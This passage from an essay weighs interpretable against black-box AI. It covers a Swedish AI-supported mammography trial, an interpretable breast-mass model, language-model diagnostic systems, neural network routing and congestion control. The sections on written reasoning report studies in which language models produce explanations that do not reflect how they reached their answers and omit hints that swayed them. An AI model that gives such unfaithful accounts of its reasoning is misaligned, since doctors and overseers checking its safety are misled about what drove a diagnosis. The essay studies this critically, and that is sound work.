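The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the votes. Those on the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those on the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff. The jurors could choose only between fixed combinations of accuracy and explanation, so the votes do not show how much accuracy they would have given up for an explanation.

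Doctors may disagree with the juries. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI. But the physicians were not asked to give up any accuracy for it, which may explain much of the difference.

Nussberger and colleagues asked the public both kinds of question, in seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. They first asked how important it was that people could understand an AI system's decisions, even if it performed accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating across 20 uses of AI was about 3.7 in both countries. People gave higher ratings when the stakes were high or the system allocated something scarce. In another study, the average stayed above 3.7 whether the system was right 60% or 90% of the time.

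Participants then moved a slider between a system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was on the accuracy side of the midpoint. The preference for accuracy was very slightly stronger when the stakes were high.

The preference for accuracy was also modest. The average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint in the published figures, so many answers probably favoured explanation. The slider may have exaggerated the preference, because a system that is "not at all accurate" is useless even if people understand it well. Real choices are more often between models that are close in accuracy, like the seizure score and the neural network.

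Neither study offered people an interpretable model that was as accurate as the black box. Van der Veer and colleagues note that with such a model, nobody would have to trade accuracy for interpretability, and the high ratings for understandable systems suggest that most people would choose it. But participants can call something important in a survey without giving anything up for it, and nobody asked them whether they would pay for developers to look for such a model, or wait while they did.

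## Breast screening with an opaque system tested in a randomised trial

Swedish researchers have run a trial close to the kind London asks for. The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), included nearly 106,000 women and tested a neural network that helps radiologists read **mammograms** (breast X-rays). Rudin and colleagues at Duke University have built an interpretable network for mammograms, but there is much less evidence for it.

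### How the system sorts mammograms

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. They discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting and **recall** a woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Many countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain double reading easily.

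Two readers still miss some cancers. An **interval cancer** is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round. In 20% to 30% of these cases, the earlier mammogram showed highly suspicious signs.

The system in the trial, Transpara 1.7.0, is a black box in both senses, because it is a deep neural network and its owner, ScreenPoint Medical, keeps the code secret. Its developers used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. They also marked cancers that were visible on older mammograms but that radiologists had missed, so the network could learn from these mistakes.

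The trial used it as follows:

1. Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. The radiologist sees the score, reads the images, and then turns on marks that circle suspicious areas. Only examinations with scores of 8 or more have marks.
4. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman. The instructions were to recall the 1% with the highest scores, except for obvious false alarms.

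The marks show where the network found something suspicious but not why. However, a radiologist can examine the circled area and assess it directly, which a judge cannot do with a predicted risk of rearrest.

### Results of the trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up. The interval cancer counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

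| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives.

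The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% in return for the lower workload. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target.

The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports the 12% reduction without this caveat, while an expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls it nonsignificant.

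The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant but hard to interpret, because sensitivity rises with every extra cancer found at screening, whether or not that cancer would ever have caused harm. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. About 420 women in the AI group and 355 in the other group were diagnosed with cancer, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Chance may explain part of this gap. AI support probably also found some cancers that would otherwise have appeared at the next screening or later, which would be a benefit. But some might never have caused harm, and finding those would be **overdiagnosis**.

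The types of tumour are partly reassuring. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade *in situ* cancers, the type most likely to stay harmless. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. If AI support finds dangerous cancers early, later screening rounds should find fewer advanced ones, but AJMC (2026) notes that the trial covered only one round. The trial also did not measure deaths. Lång told The Straits Times that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute because deaths take so long to evaluate.

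### What a trial can replace

The X-ray researchers had to suspect a shortcut before they could test for it, but a trial that counts missed cancers can detect the harm even if nobody suspects the cause. If Transpara had given low scores to many women with cancer, because of a mark left by the scanner or for any other reason, more of them would probably have had interval cancers. The trial could therefore rule out a large overall increase in missed cancers at these clinics without anyone understanding the network.

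Earlier computer-aided detection software shows why this evidence matters. It also marked suspicious areas on mammograms, so radiologists could see exactly where it had found something, but this did not make it useful. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which the detection of *in situ* cancers rose by 34% after clinics introduced the software, with no matching rise in invasive cancers. It also increased false positives, and its use in screening proved impossible to justify.

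The trial tested radiologists and software together, so it does not show how well Transpara would do alone. Lång and colleagues give the results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Transpara flagged 490 of these women as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. Recalling all 490 could have raised the number of false positives by almost half.

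In *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote argues against London that relying on tested black boxes leaves the doctor with little to do but defer. The Swedish radiologists did not know how the network had produced its strongest warnings, but they were able to reject 61% of them because they could read the mammograms themselves. Doctors would find it harder to reject a warning from a model that predicted something they could not see, such as a patient's risk of dying next year.

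The trial also leaves unclear which part of the system helped, because every radiologist in the AI group could use both the scores and the marks. The researchers showed radiologists the scores partly to make them more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk images, but the marks may have helped too.

### Other clinics, rare cancers and new versions

All the mammograms came from one type of machine and were read at a single centre, mostly by experienced radiologists. The researchers did not record ethnicity. ScreenPoint had calibrated Transpara so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score, but 21% of the Swedish ones scored 1 and only 7% scored 10. The distribution could differ at another clinic, and the same cut-off would then send a different share of women to double reading.

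Mirai, a network that predicts future breast cancer from a mammogram, has performed much better in some populations than in others. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports a concordance index between 0.76 and 0.81 in American, Swedish and Taiwanese tests. This index is similar to AUC but accounts for when the cancer appears. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an index of 0.63 among Mexican women. In that study, it was 0.63 on one manufacturer's machines and 0.55 on another's, although the uncertainty was large enough that performance may not have differed between them.

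Results from other screening programmes are more encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in a German study of 463,094 women, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 with AI support, while false positives fell. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the women may explain some of the improvement. England began a trial in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

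Even a trial as large as MASAI can miss a rare failure. If one kind of tumour made up 2% of breast cancers, each group would contain about seven cases, and AI-supported reading could miss all seven with hardly any change in the overall results.

Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, may be a real example. Radiologists found 31 cases with AI support and 40 without, although they found more of almost every other type with AI. The difference could be due to chance, but Hernström and colleagues note that a Spanish study also found fewer lobular cancers with AI. They suggest that the network may give these cancers low scores, although a study of older images does not support this. Someone who could interpret the network might be able to check whether it recognises the faint signs of lobular cancer. Anyone with access to the software could also answer the question now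 by running it on several hundred known cases.

Software updates are another problem. A drug stays the same after its trial, but ScreenPoint can replace version 1.7.0 with a new network. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so they can run later versions on them. This would quickly show whether a new version gives known cancers lower scores, but not how radiologists respond to the new scores and marks, which was part of what the trial measured.

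### Monitoring after deployment

Lång and colleagues say that clinics using such systems need to monitor how the software performs. Some failures are obvious, such as when the software failed to analyse 342 examinations in the AI group and these went through ordinary double reading instead. Failures are harder to notice when the network still produces a plausible score.

Each week, a clinic could check what share of each machine's examinations received each score. A sudden change after an update or a repair would be a reason to investigate. The Swedish researchers also watched the recall rate, because a drop could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. Neither check shows directly whether the network is finding cancers.

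Interval cancers are a better measure, but they take about two years to appear, and a single clinic has too few of them. At the rate for ordinary double reading, a clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 35. A 20% increase would mean seven more, which is close to the normal variation from year to year, so clinics would have to pool their data to detect it.

Performance could also worsen without any change to the software. Lång and colleagues warn that good results may lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over time, so monitoring has to cover the radiologists' decisions as well as the network's scores.

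### An interpretable network for breast masses

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes the interpretable network from Duke, which explains its predictions by comparing parts of a mass with stored examples. Unlike Transpara, which searches the whole mammogram, IAIA-BL starts from a mass that a radiologist has already found and estimates whether it is cancer.

It uses the mass's edge, or **margin**, as radiologists do. A circumscribed margin is sharply defined and suggests a harmless mass. A spiculated one has spikes and suggests cancer. An indistinct margin is blurred. The model works as follows:

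1. A neural network divides the image into a grid of 196 patches and describes each one with 512 numbers.
2. The model compares every patch with 11 prototypes, which are patches from training images that are typical of one kind of margin.
3. If d is the squared distance between the numbers for a patch and a prototype, and ε is a very small constant, their similarity is log((d + 1) / (d + ε)). A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 10 gives about 0.1.
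4. For each prototype, the model averages the nine highest similarities. It then combines these averages into a score for each kind of margin.
5. It calculates the risk of cancer from the three scores:

log-odds of cancer = (−16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated − 155) / 100

If the spiculated score rises by 10, the log-odds of cancer rise by 0.6, which nearly doubles the odds. The radiologist sees which part of the mass matched which stored example and can disagree with the match.

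Building the model took a lot of work from radiologists. They drew a box around the mass in each of 1,136 images from 484 patients, and one of them labelled the margins. Barnett and colleagues first tried an existing prototype network, ProtoPNet, which seemed accurate on held-out images but based its predictions on medically irrelevant parts of them. A radiologist then traced the exact margin on 30 images, and the team trained a new version with a penalty for matches outside the marked areas.

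Although the interpretable design did not prevent shortcuts, it helped the developers notice and correct one. This is probably the best evidence for the design, but heat maps have also helped developers find shortcuts in black-box models.

The table compares the AUCs of IAIA-BL and VGG-16, an ordinary neural network, on the test images. The radiologists estimated only the risk of cancer.

| | IAIA-BL | VGG-16 | Radiologists |
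|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of margin (78 images) | 0.951 | 0.947 | – |
| Cancer (75 images) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Barnett and colleagues fairly describe IAIA-BL's performance on margins as equal or better, but it did slightly worse at predicting cancer. With 75 images, the 95% confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.74 to 0.94, which is too wide to confirm a difference of 0.03 or rule out a much larger one. The researchers also left out 620 of the 1,136 masses, mostly because other tissue obscured the margin, and all the images came from one health system.

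It is also unclear how much the predictions would change treatment. American radiologists recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% risk of cancer. Barnett and colleagues point out that an estimate of 5% therefore leads to the same recommendation as one of 95%. They think a model can influence that decision only if doctors can see its reasoning. But to spare a woman a biopsy, a doctor would also need good evidence that the model's very low risk estimates were correct, and 75 images are too few to provide it.

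### Whether the model sees what the radiologist sees

Grote uses IAIA-BL as a case study and calls such models moderately interpretable, because they combine a deep network with parts that people can follow. He doubts that strongly interpretable models, such as regressions and decision trees, could match the best networks on images. He shares Rudin's objection to heat maps and thinks comparison with known cases is closer to how doctors reason.

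Grote also expects constrained models to perform more consistently across hospitals, and would choose that consistency over higher accuracy that might fall sharply in a new setting. That preference is reasonable, but Barnett and colleagues tested their model only on Duke patients, so its consistency across hospitals is unknown. Grote says that researchers still need to show that such models reduce doctors' errors. He also says it is unclear how IAIA-BL compares with unconstrained networks. Barnett and colleagues did compare them, but on too few images for a conclusive result.

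A more basic criticism is that IAIA-BL measures similarity between two lists of 512 numbers, and a radiologist cannot see what those numbers represent. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially designed noise, or the traces left by JPEG compression, could distort ProtoPNet's comparisons. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a prototype that depended more on colour than on shape, which a person could not have known from the matching pictures alone.

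Mammograms have no colour, but the same thing could happen with brightness or grain. A radiologist might see spikes in both pictures and accept the match, even though the network had matched them on contrast. The explanation would then correctly show which example the model used but mislead the radiologist about why it was chosen.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, suggests changing one property of an image, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches. This should work, but the same kind of test also works on black boxes.

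### Comparing the two approaches

Transpara has been tested in a large trial, while IAIA-BL gives reasoning that a radiologist can partly follow. No published trial appears to have compared an interpretable mammography model with a black box, or to have tested an interpretable one on new patients as they arrive. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a newer study in which eight radiologists assessed ultrasound cases alone and then with an interpretable model's risk estimates and evidence. The study did not follow women through screening.

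Rudin's proposed mandate would not currently bar Transpara, because nobody has shown that an interpretable model can search whole mammograms as accurately as Transpara does. Her weaker proposal, the duty to report, would require ScreenPoint to try an interpretable model and publish the result. Until such a model exists, a clinic that gave up AI support for the sake of interpretability would return to double reading. It would need almost twice as many readings and, on the Swedish figures, would find fewer cancers at screening.

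## Diagnosis by large language models

Rudin's proposed mandate compares a black box with an interpretable model that does the same job. That job is at least easy to define for reading mammograms, but it is harder to define for a **large language model**, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, which can read a patient's notes, ask questions and name almost any disease.

### The search for an interpretable rival

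Doctors use the six findings in the seizure score to answer one question. A doctor whose patient has a fever and weight loss must choose among hundreds of diseases, and some of the evidence may be a remark about a recent trip abroad. A points score for this task would need an item for every finding that might matter and a separate set of weights for each disease.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes diagnostic programs from decades ago that used probability theory and reached expert level in kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. Few hospitals adopted them, largely because experts first had to supply the probabilities linking findings to diseases.

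One system that survived is DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. It contains about 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings, connected by hundreds of thousands of data points. A doctor enters findings from a fixed vocabulary and gets a ranked list of diagnoses. Clicking on a diagnosis shows which findings support it and which others would strengthen it. Each link is easy to understand, although nobody could do the whole calculation by hand.

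In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared DXplain with two language models on 36 difficult cases. The cases were apparently unpublished, so the language models had probably not seen them in training. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses, and the table shows how often the list included the right one.

| | Without laboratory results | With laboratory results |
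|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 39% | 58% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the gap between 72% and 64% was only three patients. Physicians also helped DXplain by picking the findings out of the case notes, while the language models received the notes themselves. The researchers work at the laboratory that developed DXplain.

The bigger problem is that they tested language models from early 2024. On Nori and colleagues' benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right in 49% of cases and its later model o3 in 79%. Nobody appears to have run DXplain on that benchmark, so there is no good evidence that an interpretable system can match current language models.

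Feldman and colleagues did show one advantage of a readable system, since they could find out why DXplain had failed. It missed a torn aorta because it counted the patient's three weeks of pain too heavily against that diagnosis. In another case, the disease's profile lacked one of the patient's laboratory findings. Developers can correct both of these entries in DXplain, but GPT-4 had no such entries to check when it missed a diagnosis.

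### Microsoft's simulated cases

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator). Nori and colleagues describe how an earlier version of the test worked:

1. The system receives a summary of two or three sentences, such as that a woman of 29 has a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped.
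2. It asks questions and orders tests. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for.
3. The system commits to a diagnosis. A third language model compares this with the published answer and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One role keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth controls costs, and a fifth checks the panel's work. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests. The panel asked early on whether he had swallowed any sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

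The *Science* study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 more typical emergency cases. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives these results:

| | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Generalist physicians with reference materials | 36.1% | 46.8% |

Physicians without reference materials correctly diagnosed 22% of the hard cases, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). The gaps in accuracy between AI and the physicians are far too large to be chance. However, the physicians were generalists working alone, and in practice they would refer many of these cases to specialists.

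Most of the system's accuracy came from its underlying language model, GPT-5. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt correctly diagnosed 78.9% of the hard cases. Adding the panel raised accuracy by about four percentage points and cut estimated costs by about $3,000 per case, but it did not significantly improve results on the emergency cases. A doctor can read the panel's debate but cannot inspect GPT-5 itself in the same way.

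A simulation like this leaves several things unknown:

- The gatekeeper invents a plausible result when the system orders a test that the real patient never had. It has the final diagnosis, so its inventions could contain clues. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses in the earlier version and concluded that none gave the diagnosis away.
- None of the patients in the hard cases was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. The emergency cases have a similar gap, because they cover only patients whom the hospital admitted and who had a final diagnosis, as Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out.
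- Some of the reference answers may be wrong. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the diagnosis in 13. Similar errors elsewhere would blur the results, though they could hardly explain a gap of 33 points.
- The study did not test whether treatment would have been safe or whether patients would have recovered sooner.

False alarms may be the most serious of these. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches, and 990 of them have nothing dangerous. A system that flagged 5% of the 990 for a serious disease would send about 50 people for unnecessary tests. It could still score very well on a benchmark in which everyone is ill.

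### Tests with real patients

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at several stages between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the study could not test how doctors would respond to the model's advice.

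In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE, a Google system, before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that, in the 98 chats the researchers analysed, the supervising physicians flagged one invented statement and had to clarify something in five chats.

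The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 90% of patients, in the top three for 75%, and first for 56%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. Evaluators who did not know which list was whose rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but they found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had no access to medical records and could not examine patients.

These accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the diagnoses it was scored against. The clinic sent AMIE's list to the doctors before they saw the patients, and the researchers took the correct diagnosis from the patients' records eight weeks later. In 25 cases, the doctors thought the chat might have changed their approach.

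The study had no control group and excluded emergencies, pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. It shows that a clinic can use such a system under close supervision, but its evidence is far weaker than the Swedish mammography trial's. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care.

### Reasons a doctor can check

Unlike other black boxes in medicine, language models can write out reasons for their answers. Many write a series of steps, known as a **chain of thought**, before answering. These steps become part of the model's input, so they can influence the answer, which a heat map produced afterwards cannot do. But the model may give the same answer whatever the steps contain.

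Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack and writes that the patient's troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is high. This explanation is a good justification for the diagnosis because the doctor can look up the result and knows what it means. The explanation is faithful only if the troponin result helped to produce the model's answer. Someone could test this by changing the result to normal and running the model again. If the model still diagnosed a heart attack but now cited the patient's smoking, the high troponin was not necessary for the diagnosis.

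A good justification is often enough for treating one patient, even if it doesn't show how the model produced the diagnosis. If the model suggests a rare infection and cites three findings in the record, the doctor can check those findings and order a test for the infection.

Faithfulness matters more when checking whether a model is safe for other patients. A model might give chest pain less weight in women than in men. If it advised sending a woman home, its explanation might cite her normal heart tracing and her age. Both statements would be true, so a doctor who checked them against the record would find nothing wrong.

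### Experiments on written reasoning

In an experiment described in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues removed steps from models' written reasoning about medical cases to see whether the predictions changed. Only about 10% of the steps individually affected the prediction. Removing steps improved predictions about as often as it worsened them, which suggests that the models wrote much of the reasoning to fit answers they would have given anyway.

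The 10% figure may understate how much the reasoning matters, because steps can overlap. If two steps both mention a fever, removing either one could leave the prediction unchanged even if the fever was decisive. Removing both would be a better test. Still, a doctor who assumed that the diagnosis depended on a particular step would usually have been wrong.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct answers to clinical questions often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. This may be because a model can answer an easy question without using the steps it writes. A hospital therefore cannot take high accuracy as a sign that a model's reasons are faithful. The study also found that a model's answers can be consistent even when its reasoning changes between attempts.

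*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It scored the diagnoses and written reasoning of ten models on hospital patients, across 3,033 combinations of model and case. The two scores correlated at 0.85 and always differed by less than three points. The researchers conclude that this rules out superficial pattern-matching.

That conclusion seems too strong. Reasoning scored well if it cited the relevant patient data and resembled the reasoning of an expert panel. A model could reach the right diagnosis through a shortcut, then write a textbook justification for it and score well on both diagnosis and reasoning. The result shows that better diagnoses tend to come with reasons a doctor would accept, but not that those reasons produced the diagnoses. *A rubric landscape* argues more generally that researchers can measure faithfulness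 only by intervening, for example by removing a step or changing a finding.

Researchers also test models by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that favours one answer, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. They disagree about what it proves when the model doesn't. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper arguing that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can be incomplete and still be true. But if the hint were a colleague's mistaken diagnosis in the notes, the doctor would need to know that it had influenced the model's answer, and the omission would hide this.

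Some tests avoid the problem by scoring only the model's answers, not its written reasons. MamaBench, which *A rubric landscape* also describes, uses pairs of cases that are identical except for one detail that changes the correct diagnosis. A model that gives the same answer to both has either failed to use the detail or used it wrongly, even if its explanation is convincing.

### Language models that feed a readable system

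Because a language model's written reasons don't reliably describe how it reached its answer, some researchers use language models for only one part of a system and try to make the rest interpretable. In the simplest design, a language model extracts findings from a patient's notes and enters them into a readable model such as DXplain. Feldman and colleagues say their preliminary work suggests that a language model can do this reliably, but they give no figures, so the loss of accuracy is unknown.

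A doctor could compare each extracted finding with the notes and then follow how DXplain used it. This is like the seizure score, where a specialist first describes the EEG. Missed findings would be harder to notice than wrong ones, because the doctor would have to reread the notes to find them.

Feldman and colleagues' study suggests that the language model should extract all the clinical findings and leave DXplain to weigh them. When three physicians marked up the same cases, all three identified 91% of the findings. But when they marked only the findings relevant to the diagnosis, all three agreed on 20%. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 72% of cases when it received all the findings and in 64% when it received only the relevant ones.

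### Searching for the evidence behind a prediction

A second design keeps the black box and looks for a small part of the record that is enough to reproduce its prediction. Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Evidence*, do this for intensive care patients. They divide 24 hours of data into units, each of which is an hour of measurements or a few sentences from a radiology report. A search then tries combinations of units and gives each combination the score

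score = C + λ × (1 − change in predicted risk) − μ × number of units

Here C is the probability the model assigns to its original answer given only those units, and λ and μ weight the other two terms. Suppose the model predicts an 80% risk of death from the full record, λ is 1 and μ is 0.02. If the model predicts a 70% risk from two units alone, they score 0.70 + 0.90 − 0.04 = 1.56. If adding a third unit raises the predicted risk to 78%, the score rises to 0.78 + 0.98 − 0.06 = 1.70, so the search ranks the larger set higher.

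With as few as five units, the model kept over 98% of its AUC. A model with an AUC of 0.85 would then fall to no lower than 0.833. This loss is small, but because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, it could be about 5% of the model's improvement over guessing.

A doctor can read five units in a minute and check whether they are plausible grounds for the prediction, but the units don't show how the model combined them, which is also Rudin's complaint about heat maps. The search also selects evidence that reproduces the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The model Nnamdi and colleagues used is far smaller than GPT-5, so the trade-off could be different for a language model that makes open-ended diagnoses.

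### Stand-in models for a language model's predictions

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, fitted simple stand-in models to three older language models. They invented 20,000 patients with random values for 20 risk factors, including age, smoking and blood pressure. They asked each language model ten times for each patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and fitted a linear regression to the answers. They then tested the regressions on 357,113 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, of whom 6.4% had a heart attack or similar event within ten years.

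In a separate experiment, researchers asked language models to estimate kidney function from age, sex, race and a blood test. Doctors once used a formula that gave Black patients a higher estimate for the same blood result, but medical societies have rejected this adjustment for race.

| | Concordance index, heart disease | Average predicted risk | Increase in kidney estimate for Black patients |
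|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 stand-in | 0.736 | 13.7% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet stand-in | 0.740 | 11.8% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro stand-in | 0.732 | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Standard formula | 0.726 | 7.9% | 15.9% (rejected version) |

The stand-ins ranked people by risk slightly better than the standard formula did, but the one for GPT-4 predicted more than twice as many events as occurred. Han and colleagues compared the stand-ins' accuracy only with that of existing risk formulas, so their results don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by replacing the language model with a stand-in.

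The kidney result is more useful. A Black patient with failing kidneys could seem healthier than they are and be treated too late. A language model might never mention race in its written reasons, but the regression measures the effect of race. As with the shortcuts in X-ray models, researchers could also have found this effect by changing only the patient's race, but both methods required them to suspect race first.

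A regression that stands in for a language model is also limited as an explanation because it always gives the same answer to the same question, while the language models sometimes gave different ones. It therefore cannot match them exactly for every patient. A hospital could avoid this problem by using the regression itself to make predictions, but for heart disease it could just as well fit a regression to data from real patients. For open-ended diagnosis, where the language model is most valuable, nobody can list the inputs for such a regression in advance.

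### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. In a method called **activation patching**, they run a language model on two versions of a case, one with a high troponin result and one with a normal result. They then copy the numbers from one part of the network in the high-troponin run into the same part in the normal run. If the diagnosis changes to a heart attack, that part carries information about troponin that the model uses.

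This is stronger evidence than the model's written reasons, because the researchers changed the computation and saw the effect. But the method tests one suspicion at a time. To audit a single diagnosis by MAI-DxO, they would have to trace every important influence, including those nobody suspected, through a long series of questions, test results and debates between simulated doctors. They would also need access to GPT-5's internals, which OpenAI does not give to hospitals. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis today can do more by correcting a finding and running the system again, or by ordering a test that could prove the diagnosis wrong.

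## Network packet routing and the claim that efficiency is enough

Computer networks are one of the easier places to argue that a black box needs only good results, because an engineer who doubts how a program is directing data can usually measure the result within milliseconds. In medicine, it may take days to get a test that settles a doctor's doubts about a language model's diagnosis. Even so, researchers report that the people who run computer networks are reluctant to trust neural networks with important jobs.

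### How data crosses a network

A computer sends a file or a video as many small **packets**, each carrying its destination address. Machines called routers pass the packets along, using forwarding tables that list which outgoing link to use for each destination. **Routing** means choosing the paths that fill in these tables. The usual method gives every link a weight and finds the path with the lowest total weight.

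Fixed link costs do not reflect congestion. In *Towards Near-Real-Time Telemetry-Aware Routing with Neural Routing Algorithms*, Boltres, Freymuth and colleagues (2026) present LOGGIA, a neural network that sets link costs from recent traffic measurements. A router may have only a few nanoseconds per packet, too little time to run a neural network, so LOGGIA updates the routing tables every few milliseconds and the router looks up each packet's route as before. In simulations, LOGGIA delivered more data than the usual shortest-path methods. Earlier neural methods failed once the simulation included the time that measurements take to cross the network.

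**Congestion control** sets how fast each computer sends. If packets reach a router faster than it can pass them on, they wait in a queue. When the queue is full, the router drops packets and the sender has to send them again. A classic rule raises the sending rate by a fixed amount while there is no congestion and halves it when congestion appears. Newer rules are also readable, but they have many settings. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ACC*, report that engineers usually need weeks or months to tune them for a large data centre.

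### What a learned controller observes, decides and is rewarded for

A program can instead learn congestion control by **reinforcement learning**, trying out actions and adjusting itself to earn more reward. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, describe such a controller at the chip company NVIDIA. A separate copy manages each connection. It receives the connection's sending rates, its own recent decisions and the time a packet takes to reach the receiver and come back. It has no information about other connections. Its decision is a number by which it multiplies the sending rate, so 0.9 means sending 10% more slowly. The reward is

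reward = −(target − max(delay ratio − β, 0) × √rate)²

The delay ratio is the round-trip time divided by what it would be on an empty network, and the rate is a share of the link's capacity. The engineers set the target to 0.064 and β, the delay they tolerate, to 1.5. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the expression in brackets is zero.

Suppose 64 connections share a link equally. Each has a rate of 1/64, whose square root is 1/8. The reward is then zero when the delay ratio is about 2.0, because (2.0 − 1.5) × 1/8 is about 0.064. If one connection sends at four times its fair share with the same delay, the product doubles to about 0.128, and that connection earns less reward until it slows down. The formula therefore encourages fairness as well as low delay.

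### The case for judging a network by its results

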